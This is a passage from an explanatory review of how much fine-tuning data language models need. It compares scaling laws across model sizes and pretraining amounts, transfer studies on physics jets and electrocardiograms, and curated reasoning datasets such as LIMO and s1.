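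These results are good evidence that larger models need less data to reach a given loss. They don't show that larger models saturate sooner, because that depends on the cut-off used to define saturation. Suppose a team stops adding data when tripling it would lower the loss by less than 0.02. For German translation, the formula predicts that the team would stop at about 250,000 examples with the 8-billion-parameter model and about 340 million with the 1-billion-parameter model, though the second figure is far outside the range of the experiment. If the team instead stops when tripling the data would remove less than 10% of the loss above the floor, it would never stop with either model.

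### What the form of the law assumes

The equal percentage return is built into the law. Multiplying the two power laws together guarantees it, so the law can only be evidence for equal returns if it fits better than a law without that property. Zhang and colleagues tried an additive form, which is standard for pretraining:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

In the additive form, a small model and a small dataset each add a separate penalty to the loss. More data therefore lowers the loss by the same absolute amount at every model size, but that amount is a larger percentage of a larger model's loss above the floor. For example, if the data penalty is 0.10 and β is 0.15, tripling the data removes 0.015. A small model with a size penalty of 0.20 starts 0.30 above the floor, so this gap shrinks by 5%. A large model with a size penalty of 0.05 starts 0.15 above the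 floor, so its gap shrinks by 10%.

The data to target also behaves differently. Solving for the data needed to reach a loss of *L*\* gives

$$D = \left(\frac{B}{L^* - E - A/N^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Under the additive law, a larger model needs less data to reach a given target, but even an infinitely large one needs some, because only more data reduces the data penalty. A small enough model can't reach the target with any amount of data, because its size penalty alone keeps it above the target. Under the multiplicative law, any model can reach any target above the floor with enough data, and the amount it needs shrinks towards zero as the model grows.

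To choose between the two laws, the researchers fitted them to part of the results and predicted the rest, including all results from the 16-billion-parameter models. With full fine-tuning, the multiplicative law had an average error of 0.0052 on German translation and 0.0075 on Chinese, compared with 0.012 and 0.021 for the additive law. On summaries the two were nearly tied. With LoRA, the additive law did slightly better on German and clearly better on summaries. The evidence for the multiplicative law, and for equal percentage returns, therefore comes mostly from two translation tasks.

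It also rests on a fit to four model sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The 16-billion-parameter English-Chinese model, which was left out of the fit, did worse than predicted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to unstable pretraining. With LoRA on Chinese, the average error on the held-out points was 0.026, about as large as the benefit of tripling the data for the smallest model.

The German result has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues also scored the translations and summaries with automatic quality measures. When they varied model size and fine-tuning data, lower loss went with higher quality in eight of nine combinations of task and method, with correlations of −0.89 or stronger. The exception was full fine-tuning on German, the setting with the largest size exponent, where the correlation was only −0.18. The elevenfold saving in data needed to reach a given loss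 may therefore not be a saving in data needed to reach a given translation quality.

### Newer results from language models

The multiplicative law predicts that multiplying the number of fine-tuning examples by a given factor cuts the loss by the same percentage at every model size. The closest later check is O'Neill and colleagues' Qwen3 experiment, in which tripling the examples cut the loss by nearly the same percentage at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

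The agreement is a little less exact than it looks, because the percentages are of the total loss, including the floor. For example, if the floor is 0.2, a 20% cut lowers a small model's loss from 0.5 to 0.4, which removes 33% of its loss above the floor. The same cut lowers a large model's loss from 0.4 to 0.32, which removes 40%. So if the floor is well above zero, equal percentage cuts in total loss mean that the larger model's loss above the floor falls by a slightly larger percentage, as in the additive law. Three amounts of data per model are too few to estimate the floor.

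All three authors work at Baseten, and the datasets come from its customers, so the company has a commercial interest in fine-tuning being worthwhile. A model drafted each training response, an evaluator graded it and explained any failure, and the model revised it until it passed. The data therefore contained few of the contradictions and errors found in most teams' data, and returns might be more uneven without that cleaning.

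O'Neill and colleagues also fitted the effect of size alone, at a fixed 5,000 examples, on six models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Across four datasets, the size exponents were between 0.31 and 0.40 for LoRA and between 0.40 and 0.51 for full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning range overlaps with the translation results, and in both studies full fine-tuning has the larger exponent. Each exponent has wide uncertainty because the fits use only six model sizes. One can't simply divide these size exponents by a data exponent to find how much data is needed to reach a target, because the size fit and the data comparison may imply different floors.

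Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total parameter count can overstate their effective size. One that O'Neill and colleagues tested has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion at a time. After fine-tuning, its loss typically matched that of an ordinary model with about 8.5 billion. Across three such models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, the best estimate of this equivalent size was the geometric mean of the total and active parameter counts (the square root of their product). A developer who counted total parameters would underestimate how much fine-tuning data these models need.

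Results for accuracy differ from those for loss. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, accuracy tended to rise more steeply with fine-tuning data in the largest models, which had 70 billion parameters, than in smaller ones. If large models had little left to learn, we would expect their accuracy to rise less steeply.

Extra data can give models of different sizes equal returns in loss and still give larger models steeper accuracy curves. Suppose again that a problem needs eight correct steps, and that some amount of extra data removes a fifth of any model's errors per step. A weak model's error rate per step falls from 40% to 32%, and its accuracy on whole problems rises from 2% to 5%. A better model's error rate falls from 20% to 16%, and its accuracy rises from 17% to 25%. A very good model's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, and its accuracy rises from 66% to 72%. The middle model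 gains the most percentage points, although the data cut all three error rates by the same proportion. The weak model gains the most relative to its starting accuracy, so which curve looks steepest depends on the scale of the plot. The 70-billion-parameter results are therefore evidence about the accuracy gained per example, and against early saturation, but they don't show that large models learn more from each example in any sense beyond these accuracy gains.

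### Jets and heartbeats

Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of size on transfer outside language and got results that point in opposite directions.

The first is about particle physics. A quark or gluon produced in a collider appears in the detector as a spray of particles called a jet, and physicists want to know what kind of particle each jet came from. Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, trained transformers with about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters to sort simulated jets into ten classes. Some models started from scratch. The others first trained on 25.6 million jets of other kinds, either only ordinary quark and gluon jets or a mixture that also included decays of hypothetical heavy particles. The mixture matched the final task better because most of the ten classes are also decays of heavy particles.

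Pretraining on the mixture lowered the loss at every model size, and lowered it more for larger models. The benefit also grew with model size in the Python experiment, where the size exponent was 0.38. But Uslu and colleagues didn't convert the improvement into an equivalent number of jets, so they have no exponent to compare with that one. Their result supports only indirectly the claim that larger models need less fine-tuning data to reach a given level of performance.

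For models trained from scratch, the best use of ten times the fine-tuning compute was a model about 3.3 times larger and 3.0 times as many jets. After pretraining on the full mixture, the best use was a model only 1.7 times larger and 6.0 times as many jets. Pretraining on ordinary jets alone left the balance almost the same as training from scratch. So for the models with the most useful pretraining, more of the extra compute should go to data, even though each had up to about 77 million jets to learn from. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a well-pretrained model soon runs out of things to learn. The mixture was both more varied than the ordinary jets and closer to the target, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

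The second study, *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026), used electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It fitted Hernandez and colleagues' formula for effective data transferred to results from six medical tasks. The size exponent was negative on all six, meaning that pretraining saved larger models less data.

This is weaker evidence against the language results than it seems. The models in this fit were pretrained on 2.3 million recordings to predict six labels assigned by experts, a much narrower objective than predicting the next token of arbitrary text. A small network can learn nearly everything this task requires. On new recordings from the pretraining dataset, the loss stopped improving beyond about a million parameters, and Li and colleagues conclude that data was the bottleneck. If the larger models learned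 no more in pretraining than the smaller ones, they had nothing extra to transfer. Li and colleagues also pretrained transformers to fill in missing heartbeats, which is much more like language modelling, and found that those models kept improving with size, but they fitted the transfer formula only to the models trained on labels.

The two groups also used different fitting methods. Hernandez and colleagues restricted their formula to cases where fine-tuning data was scarce. Li and colleagues drew smooth curves through their results, picked random points from the curves and fitted the formula to those. Points from one smooth curve are not independent measurements, so picking more of them doesn't make the exponent more certain.

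The data exponents on three of the tasks were 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 in the Python experiment, which suggests that something is wrong. With an exponent of 1.78, ten times the fine-tuning data would multiply the data saved by 60. A likely cause is that the curves for models trained from scratch had nearly flattened, so a tiny difference in loss corresponded to a very large difference in data. Li and colleagues interpret the large exponents as a sign that the pretraining and target data are similar, while Hernandez and colleagues interpret a small data exponent that way.

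A large pretrained model may reach the target with fewer fine-tuning examples than a small one, even if a negative size exponent is taken at face value. The exponent could be negative because large models learn the task efficiently from scratch, which leaves less data for pretraining to save.

### What more pretraining leaves for fine-tuning

A larger model might need less fine-tuning data because it learns more from the same pretraining text. If so, it helps to know the most that pretraining could do for a given task. Barnett's transfer gap is what would remain for fine-tuning to learn after unlimited pretraining, and it shows how close one real model was to that limit.

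For the invented encyclopedia, the gap is 2.57, and the part of the loss that more pretraining could still remove had shrunk to about 0.05 by the end of the model's pretraining. Unlimited further pretraining would therefore lower the loss above the floor by only 2%, the same reduction that 17% more fine-tuning data would give. For the mathematics papers, the gap is 0.17 and the removable part is about 0.04, so unlimited pretraining would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Matching that would take about 40 times as much fine-tuning data, though this figure is very rough because the 95% interval for the gap extends down to zero. A developer should spend on examples of the task when the gap is large and on pretraining when it is small.

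This does not measure the effect of model size. Barnett planned to vary it but found that fitting a third variable would take too many resources. He speculates that the gap shrinks as models grow. If the gap and the part of the loss that depends on pretraining both shrank by the same power of model size, his formula would match Zhang and colleagues' law for any fixed amount of pretraining. Larger models would then need less data to reach a target and would get the same percentage return from more of it. But if the gap stayed the same as models grew, a larger model could not make up for a lack of examples of a truly unfamiliar subject.

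For images, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, put all three quantities into one additive law:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{D_p^{-a}}{w_p} + \frac{M^{-b}}{w_m} + \frac{D_f^{-c}}{w_f}$$

*D_p* is the number of pretraining images, *M* is the model size, *D_f* is the number of fine-tuning images, and the *w*s are constants. The formula was fitted to image classifiers of four sizes, from 2.5 to 38 million parameters, on four target datasets. On three of these, the size exponent for loss was between 0.82 and 0.87 and the fine-tuning exponent was between 0.44 and 0.60. On the fourth, a set of small images in ten categories, four model sizes were not enough to estimate the size exponent reliably. The fit gave 25.4, which would mean that doubling the model shrinks the size penalty by a factor of 45 million.

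Yang and colleagues found that larger classifiers had lower loss with the same data, which supports the claim that larger models need less data to reach a given loss. They chose an additive formula, in which adding data lowers loss by the same absolute amount at every model size, so that pattern isn't a finding.

### Could the data exponent itself improve?

In all of these loss formulas, the exponent on fine-tuning data stays the same however good the pretrained model is. A better model starts at a lower loss, but its curve is equally steep. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) examines when the steepness could change too.

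They split a pretrained network into a lower part, which turns the input into features, and an upper part, which turns features into an answer. They assume that one can solve the new task almost perfectly by inserting a third piece, an adapter, between the two. If the new task is to recognize beds in clip art, and the network already recognizes beds in photographs, the adapter only has to translate clip-art features into photograph features. Fine-tuning then consists of finding the right adapter from *n* examples, and the expected error is at most

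$$C \, n^{-\frac{2sq}{2sq+1}}$$

times a factor that grows only logarithmically. Here *s* is the smoothness of the upper part (at most 1), and *q* is larger when the adapters are simpler. With *s* equal to 1, an increase in *q* from 0.5 to 2 raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.8. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, cutting the error bound to a tenth would take 100 times the data in the first case and about 18 times in the second. So if more pretraining makes the necessary adapter simpler, each further batch of examples becomes worth more.

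Fukuchi and colleagues prove that the improvement follows if simpler adapters suffice, but they leave open how to pretrain a model to meet that condition. Scale in their theorem is the amount of pretraining data, not the number of parameters. Their tests do vary model size, but each compares only two sizes. In one, an image network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million needed a deeper one. Neither test measured how error falls with the number of examples.

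The theorem shows how each fine-tuning example could help larger models more. The Qwen3 results suggest that any such effect is small between 4 and 14 billion parameters, at least when measured by loss.

### When longer pretraining backfires

A developer with a fixed budget can make a model larger or train it for longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, doubling a model's size reduced the need for fine-tuning data more than doubling its pretraining data did. They fitted their law a second time with pretraining tokens in place of parameters, using versions of the 1-billion-parameter models saved partway through pretraining. With full fine-tuning, the exponents for pretraining data were 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11 on the three tasks, about half the exponents for model size or less. By the equal-loss argument, doubling the pretraining data divides the fine-tuning data needed to reach a target loss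 by 2.3 to 2.6, while doubling the model's size divides it by 5.4 to 11.

Even this probably overstates the benefit of longer pretraining. A version saved partway through a run is usually worse than a model whose whole schedule was planned for that number of tokens, because its learning rate hasn't finished decreasing.

More pretraining can hurt, as Springer and colleagues found with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. This seems to contradict the formulas of Zhang and colleagues and of Barnett, in which more pretraining always helps.

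The studies cover very different ranges of tokens per parameter, however. The OLMo model did worse after 3,000 tokens per parameter than after 2,300. Zhang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models were trained on at most about 280, and Barnett's model on about 110. The 7-billion-parameter models in which Springer and colleagues saw no decline were trained on at most about 430. These results are consistent with the idea that more pretraining helps for a long time, then starts to hurt small models trained on an extreme amount of text. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in their data, training settings and fine-tuning tasks.

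Han and colleagues' later work on weight decay suggests that part of the damage may come from settings that developers chose to minimize pretraining loss, and may be avoidable. They didn't test this directly by repeating the OLMo comparison with different settings.

None of this work on overtraining measured how many examples a model needs. Springer and colleagues compared scores after a given round of tuning. If a longer-trained model scores lower with the same examples, it would presumably need more to catch up, or might never do so. Comparisons of models by size should therefore also consider pretraining. A small model that has seen thousands of tokens per parameter might need more fine-tuning data than its size suggests, and comparing it with a large model that has seen far fewer would then overstate the effect of size.

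### Predicting how many examples a task needs

The exponents vary so much between tasks that a team can't look up the right one for its own task. It could fine-tune on several amounts of data and extend the curve, but it would first have to pay for the data. Je and Raffel developed a way to estimate the curve from 32 labelled examples, without any fine-tuning.

The gradient for an example is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. If the gradients for different examples point the same way, learning from one also helps with the others, and a few examples should be enough. If they conflict, the model has to learn many separate things. Je and Raffel run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, take the 10% on which it is least confident, and label 32 of those. They then calculate how well each pair of gradients agrees and take the median.

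A simple linear regression turns this number into a prediction of the area under the task's learning curve, where 1 means that the model needs almost no data and 0 that it needs all of it. They fit the regression on 29 of their 30 tasks and predict the remaining one. If the predicted area is *U*, the curve is

$$f(x) = x^{p}, \quad p = \frac{1 - U}{U}$$

where *x* runs from 0 to 1 as the data goes up to 5,000 examples on a logarithmic scale, and *f* is the share of the possible improvement. With an area of 0.8, a model gets 90% of the improvement from about 270 examples. With an area of 0.5, it takes about 2,100.

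The predicted areas were off by 8.6% on average, and the method would typically have avoided hundreds of unnecessary labels per task. Agreement between gradients tracked the true area fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.675, and did better than the model's average confidence or the size of its gradients. The model's performance before fine-tuning was not a reliable guide either, since tasks with similar starting accuracy could need very different amounts of data. A larger model usually starts with higher accuracy, but a team can't tell from this alone how many examples it will need to reach its target.

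Je and Raffel used only one model, which was already instruction-tuned. To use their method on a model of another size, a team would probably have to refit the regression, which means collecting full learning curves for that model on a range of tasks.

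## Whether a few curated examples can replace a large reasoning dataset

A team that can't predict its learning curve might still hope that a small, carefully chosen set of examples will be enough. LIMA made this plausible for chat. In early 2025, two groups reported that about 1,000 worked solutions could also turn a chat model into a strong solver of competition mathematics problems, which look much harder than chat because one mistake can ruin a long solution.

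These solutions were much longer than those in older datasets. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It tries an approach, checks intermediate results and goes back when something looks wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had learned to do this mainly through RL. Anyone could collect its written reasoning, known as *traces*, and fine-tune another model on it.

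### Eight hundred solutions from tens of millions of problems

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and dropped every one that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger 32-billion-parameter reasoning model then tried each remaining problem 32 times. Ye and colleagues kept the 2,125 problems that it solved one to three times, which were very hard but solvable.

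Three reasoning models, including R1, then wrote several solutions to each problem. After reading them, the team devised a score for solution quality. The score is weighted 30% on length, 25% on tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might", 25% on connectives such as "therefore", and 20% on checking words such as "verify". The team took the highest-scoring solution to each problem and kept the top 800 of these. Apart from length, the score only counts words, so it measures how a solution is written, not whether its steps are correct.

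They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 800 examples for 15 passes. Alibaba had already post-trained this model to follow instructions, so it is not a base model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on two much larger public datasets. NuminaMath has conventional step-by-step solutions, and OpenThoughts has R1's traces for mathematics, science, code and puzzles.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
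| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO, 800 examples | 63.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

(AIME 2024 has 30 competition questions, and MATH500 has 500, many of them easier.)

Ye and colleagues explain the result with the *LIMO hypothesis*, short for "less is more for reasoning". Under this hypothesis, a few well-designed demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning if the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the examples show in explicit, detailed steps how to use it. They also make the bold but testable claim that these two conditions, not the complexity of the task, determine how many examples a model needs.

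Some of the gains are hard to explain except as elicitation. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model's score rose from 48.0% to 70.7%, although all 800 examples were mathematics problems. These can't have taught it much biology, so it probably learned to reason for longer before answering, which helped it use what it already knew.

The other model fine-tuned on a small dataset, s1, had the same starting model and used 1,000 examples. Its developers picked them from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and reported a score of 56.7% on AIME 2024. Training on the whole pool brought no substantial gain over the 1,000. Picking 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, made AIME 2024 scores about 30% worse on average. The s1 score was not due to fine-tuning alone, because it also depended on budget forcing, a method that controls how long the model reasons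 when answering.

### Which examples and which starting model

Ye and colleagues tested both of their conditions. To test whether the quality of the examples matters, they took 500 problems that each had several correct solutions and sorted the solutions into five levels by score. They trained a model on each level, and each lower level gave worse results on AIME 2024 and MATH500.

The choice of problems mattered too. The team had R1 solve 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME exams, and fine-tuned a model on each set. Changing only the problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5% with the AIME set. That set is both the hardest and the most similar to the test, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from difficulty. The same model scored 91.2% on MATH500 without training on any problems from that source, which suggests that similarity doesn't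 fully explain the gain.

The starting model made the largest difference. After fine-tuning on the same 800 examples, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored 9.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3% for Qwen2.5. The two models have the same size and architecture, and Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. This explanation is probably mostly right, but the models also had different post-training, and Qwen2.5 scored 16.5% before fine-tuning, which is higher than Qwen1.5's score after it.

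This result can't easily confirm the hypothesis, because Ye and colleagues don't separately measure whether a model's knowledge is complete enough. If a model does badly after training on 800 good examples, one can always conclude that it lacked the knowledge and keep the hypothesis. The part about task complexity is easier to refute, because it implies that harder problems shouldn't need more examples.

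### Wrong answers, scrambled digits and shuffled steps

If the examples only demonstrate how to use existing knowledge, the mathematics in them might not even have to be correct. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the solutions in various ways to find out. (This is a different Li from those behind the LLaMA-2 and electrocardiogram studies.) They used the same Qwen starting model and 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, and averaged the results over four mathematics tests:

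| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
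| Steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Training on wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, while shuffling the steps eliminated the entire gain. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and the content of its steps has little effect.

After training on examples with only two thirds of the steps deleted, the model used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy was below the starting model's. Imitating the wording and length of careful reasoning therefore doesn't help the model. It needs examples where a check or a change of direction follows from the earlier steps.

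If 70% of the digits are replaced and each replacement is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that learns to predict this text will still assign the highest probability to the correct digit, which makes the result for 70% less surprising. With every digit replaced, all ten are equally likely, so the model learns to write random numbers and accuracy collapses. Fine-tuning therefore seems to tolerate a lot of random error, but the content of the examples still matters.

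Structure and content are also hard to separate. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain mostly correct steps. A shuffled solution contains steps that use results before they are derived, which is arguably a fault in content too. The safest reading is that the model needs examples whose steps follow from each other, but their conclusions don't have to be correct.

This favours the superficial view, since solutions with wrong answers can hardly teach the model much mathematics. In their October 2026 review, Yu and colleagues cite an even more extreme case, in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. But describing what the model learns from such examples as "format" stretches the word. In LIMA, format meant things like tone and layout. Most people would say that knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a skill, even if the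 model had picked up each part of it in pretraining.

### Harder questions need more examples

LIMO's results show more benefit from extra data than its name suggests. When Ye and colleagues trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200 and 2,000 of their 2,125 problems, AIME 2024 scores were 57.5%, 63.3%, 64.2% and 69.6%. They describe diminishing returns beyond 800 problems, which is true per example. But the gain per doubling of the data was fairly steady, at 5.8 points from 400 to 800 and about 4.8 from 800 to 2,000, even though each larger set included solutions with lower quality scores. MATH500 scores barely rose further, but at around 95% they had little room to improve.

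Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, separated easy questions from hard ones. They divided AIME 2024 into 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard questions, based on how various models had done on them. They then fine-tuned the same Qwen starting model on different numbers of R1's solutions, taken from a public collection after removing those with wrong answers. Each model tried every question eight times. The last three rows show public models that other teams fine-tuned on far more data:

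| Examples | Medium questions | Hard questions | All of AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.8% | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 58.8% | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 38.5% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 63.8% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 95.0% | 47.9% | 64.2% |
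| 800,000 (R1-Distill) | 92.5% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 97.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% |

On the medium questions, nearly all of the improvement comes between 100 and 1,000 examples, as the superficial view would predict if the model had to pick up a new way of working. The topic of the examples hardly mattered. Models trained on 1,000 solutions from a single branch of mathematics, such as algebra or number theory, all scored between 51% and 59% overall. The result on medium questions is somewhat circular, because Sun and colleagues defined these as the questions that models trained on small sets, such as LIMO, mostly got right. But they didn't use the random sets in the table for that definition, and models trained on those sets did just as well.

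Accuracy on the hard questions rises later and more slowly, which counts against the claim that a task's complexity doesn't affect how many examples it needs. A defender of the claim could answer that the model has the ability after 1,000 examples but uses it unreliably. Sun and colleagues have evidence for this. LIMO solved about 88% of the questions at least once in eight attempts, almost the same as R1's 90%, but its average accuracy was 54%, compared with R1's 79%.

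They traced one such failure to a single step. A hard geometry question breaks into four parts, which LIMO solved separately 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts 19% for the whole question, and LIMO got it right in one of its eight attempts. QwQ-32B, a model with large-scale RL training, solved the fourth part 87.5% of the time and the whole question 75% of the time. So more training may be improving reliability rather than teaching new methods, as with the LLaMA-2 model that answered each school problem 256 times. A user who needs a correct answer on the first attempt still needs a model with that extra training.

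Sun and colleagues also compared choosing examples carefully with using more of them. For each hard test question, they looked up the 90 most similar problems in the collection, which gave roughly 1,000 in total. A model trained on these scored 33.6% on the hard questions, compared with 28.4% for a random set of the same size. Doubling the random set raised the score by more, 7 points according to their text and 10 according to their full results. Since they chose the similar problems by looking at the test, ordinary curation would presumably help less.

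These differences are small for this kind of test, since eight attempts at 12 questions make 96 answers, and 5 points is about five of them. Across all 30 questions, the similar set and the random set scored almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. The least similar problems gave 49.6%, which suggests that choosing examples badly lowers the score more than choosing them well raises it.

In Sun and colleagues' table, a model trained on 5,000 random solutions did about as well as public models trained on 114,000 and 800,000 examples. Only the model trained on about a million examples did clearly better, by 9 points. The comparison is rough because the public models differ in their mix of subjects and training settings. Still, for this starting model, a few thousand good examples seem to provide most of the benefit, while 800 miss a good deal of it. These results support a more moderate position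 than Sun and colleagues' claim that scaling up the dataset is more effective than curating it.

Neither approach worked on the extremely hard questions. None of the models trained on 2,000 or more examples, including OpenThinker2, solved any of them in any attempt. R1 solved them only 9% of the time, and the models that learned from it tended to copy its strategies. Sun and colleagues compared solutions to medium questions and found that about half were almost identical in approach to R1's and the rest were mostly similar.

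The s1 developers found that random selection does much worse, which seems to contradict all this. The difference may come from the pools the two groups sampled. Sun and colleagues drew at random from R1's correct solutions to competition-style problems, so much of the selection had already happened, while the s1 developers drew from a mixed pool of uneven quality.

### The teacher and the ceiling it sets

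The choice of the model that writes the solutions can matter more than the choice of problems. The original s1 was trained on solutions by Google's Gemini, and a later version, s1.1, was trained on R1's solutions to the same 1,000 questions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, s1.1 scored about 20 points higher than s1 on AIME 2024 (56.3% versus 35.8%). By comparison, choosing problems to resemble the test made almost no difference overall.

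Adding fine-tuning data can also stop helping because the student has caught up with its teacher, even if the student could still improve. Li and colleagues found that 17,000 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview were no better than 7,000. But the model trained on 7,000 had already matched its teacher on AIME 2024, at 33.3%, and was ahead of it or within 3 points on the other four tests, so more solutions from the same teacher could add little. With R1 as the teacher, the student kept improving between 4,000 and 64,000 examples, although 16,000 were enough to raise its average from 54.2% to 69.4%. The point at which more data stops helping therefore depends on both the student and the teacher.

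### What the example count leaves out

LIMO's 800 examples are only those used in the final round of training. Ye and colleagues selected them from tens of millions of problems, keeping fewer than one in ten thousand. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each problem in the initial pool at least once. The 32-billion-parameter model made another 68,000 attempts at the 2,125 problems that remained after filtering, and many more at problems the researchers then rejected.

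The model wasn't trained on the rejected problems, so they don't weaken the scientific claim that 800 examples can be enough to train on. But they matter a great deal to a team that wants a similar set for, say, tax law, because it would first need to collect a large pool of problems with checkable answers and then discard most of them.

The teacher is a more serious omission, because its abilities do reach the student through the solutions. R1 learned to reason from large-scale RL. Another of LIMO's teachers, R1-Distill, which also judged the difficulty of the problems, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. So a small set can replace a large dataset when someone has already used a large dataset, or a lot of RL, to build the teacher. LIMO is good evidence that one model can pass on a way of reasoning with few examples, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have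 created that way of reasoning with 800 examples in the first place.

LIMO's examples are also long, with solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. The set could therefore contain up to 13 million tokens, compared with 750,000 in LIMA's 1,000 examples.

What the starting model had already learned also matters, as Ye and colleagues argue. They note that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice the size of Llama 2's entire training text. Sun and colleagues add that Qwen models already tend to check their work and backtrack, while Llama models don't. If Qwen2.5 had seen similar worked solutions in pretraining or in Alibaba's post-training, the 800 examples would be prompting it to use what it had already learned. The LIMO hypothesis allows for this, but the full count of reasoning examples would then include an unknown number from Alibaba's training.

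LIMO's comparison may also understate how well the larger datasets work. Training on NuminaMath made the starting model worse, so beating it is weak evidence, yet the LIMO paper's abstract uses it to represent earlier fine-tuned models. OpenThoughts is a better comparison. Ye and colleagues trained a model on its 114,000 examples and got 50.2% on AIME 2024. The OpenThoughts project's own model, OpenThinker-32B, was trained from the same starting model on a set of the same size and scored 64.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests. LIMO scored 53.8% in those tests, which put it below the OpenThoughts model instead of above it.

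Sun and colleagues probably tested the first version of LIMO, from February 2025, while the 63.3% comes from a version revised that July. The revised version may match OpenThinker, which would still be remarkable for 800 examples but far from the 13-point lead in the original comparison.

Scores on AIME 2024 are generally hard to compare between papers. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.0% in Ye and colleagues' table and 33.3% in Li and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues measured s1 at about 20 points below its reported score, and they suspect that some published figures come from a single lucky run. If they ran s1 without budget forcing, that could also explain part of the gap.

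### Had the model seen the tests?

The starting model's training data may have included the AIME 2024 questions, in which case fine-tuning might have helped the model recall answers. Ye and colleagues removed any overlap between their examples and the tests, but nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen's pretraining text.

Newer tests suggest that contamination explains at most a small part of LIMO's score. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, reports that the first version scored 44.6% on AIME 2025. The competition had only just taken place, so no model could have trained on its questions. Sun and colleagues list LIMO's reported score on the 2024 questions as 56.7%. The 12-point drop could reflect contamination, but the 2025 questions also seem to be harder. The starting model answered four of the 2024 questions correctly in more than half of its attempts, but only one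 of the 2025 questions.

Ye and colleagues also built tests from recent Chinese exams, whose answers the starting model was less likely to have seen. On problems from the 2024 Chinese high school league, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 84.2%. Sun and colleagues found smaller gains on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test that needs specialised knowledge. LIMO got 7.6% of the open-ended questions right, compared with 5.6% for the starting model. This is consistent with both conditions of the LIMO hypothesis, since learning to reason for longer can't make up for knowledge that the model doesn't have.

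### Data selection in 2026

Later work still favors hard, varied examples but no longer limits them to a thousand. In *MMFineReason*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1.8 million problems with images, mostly mathematics and science, and used it to fine-tune models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then had a 4-billion-parameter model try each problem four times and kept only those it never solved. Fine-tuning on the remaining 123,000 problems, 7% of the total, gave performance close to that of the full set.

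Lin and colleagues call this a "less is more" phenomenon, but their dataset of 123,000 examples is more than 150 times the size of LIMO. The result shows that easy problems add little, which is a weaker claim than saying a few hard ones are enough. The team also picked out the hard problems only after a 235-billion-parameter teacher model had generated 2.3 million solutions, containing 8.8 billion tokens, so the selection reduced the training data but not the data they had to generate.

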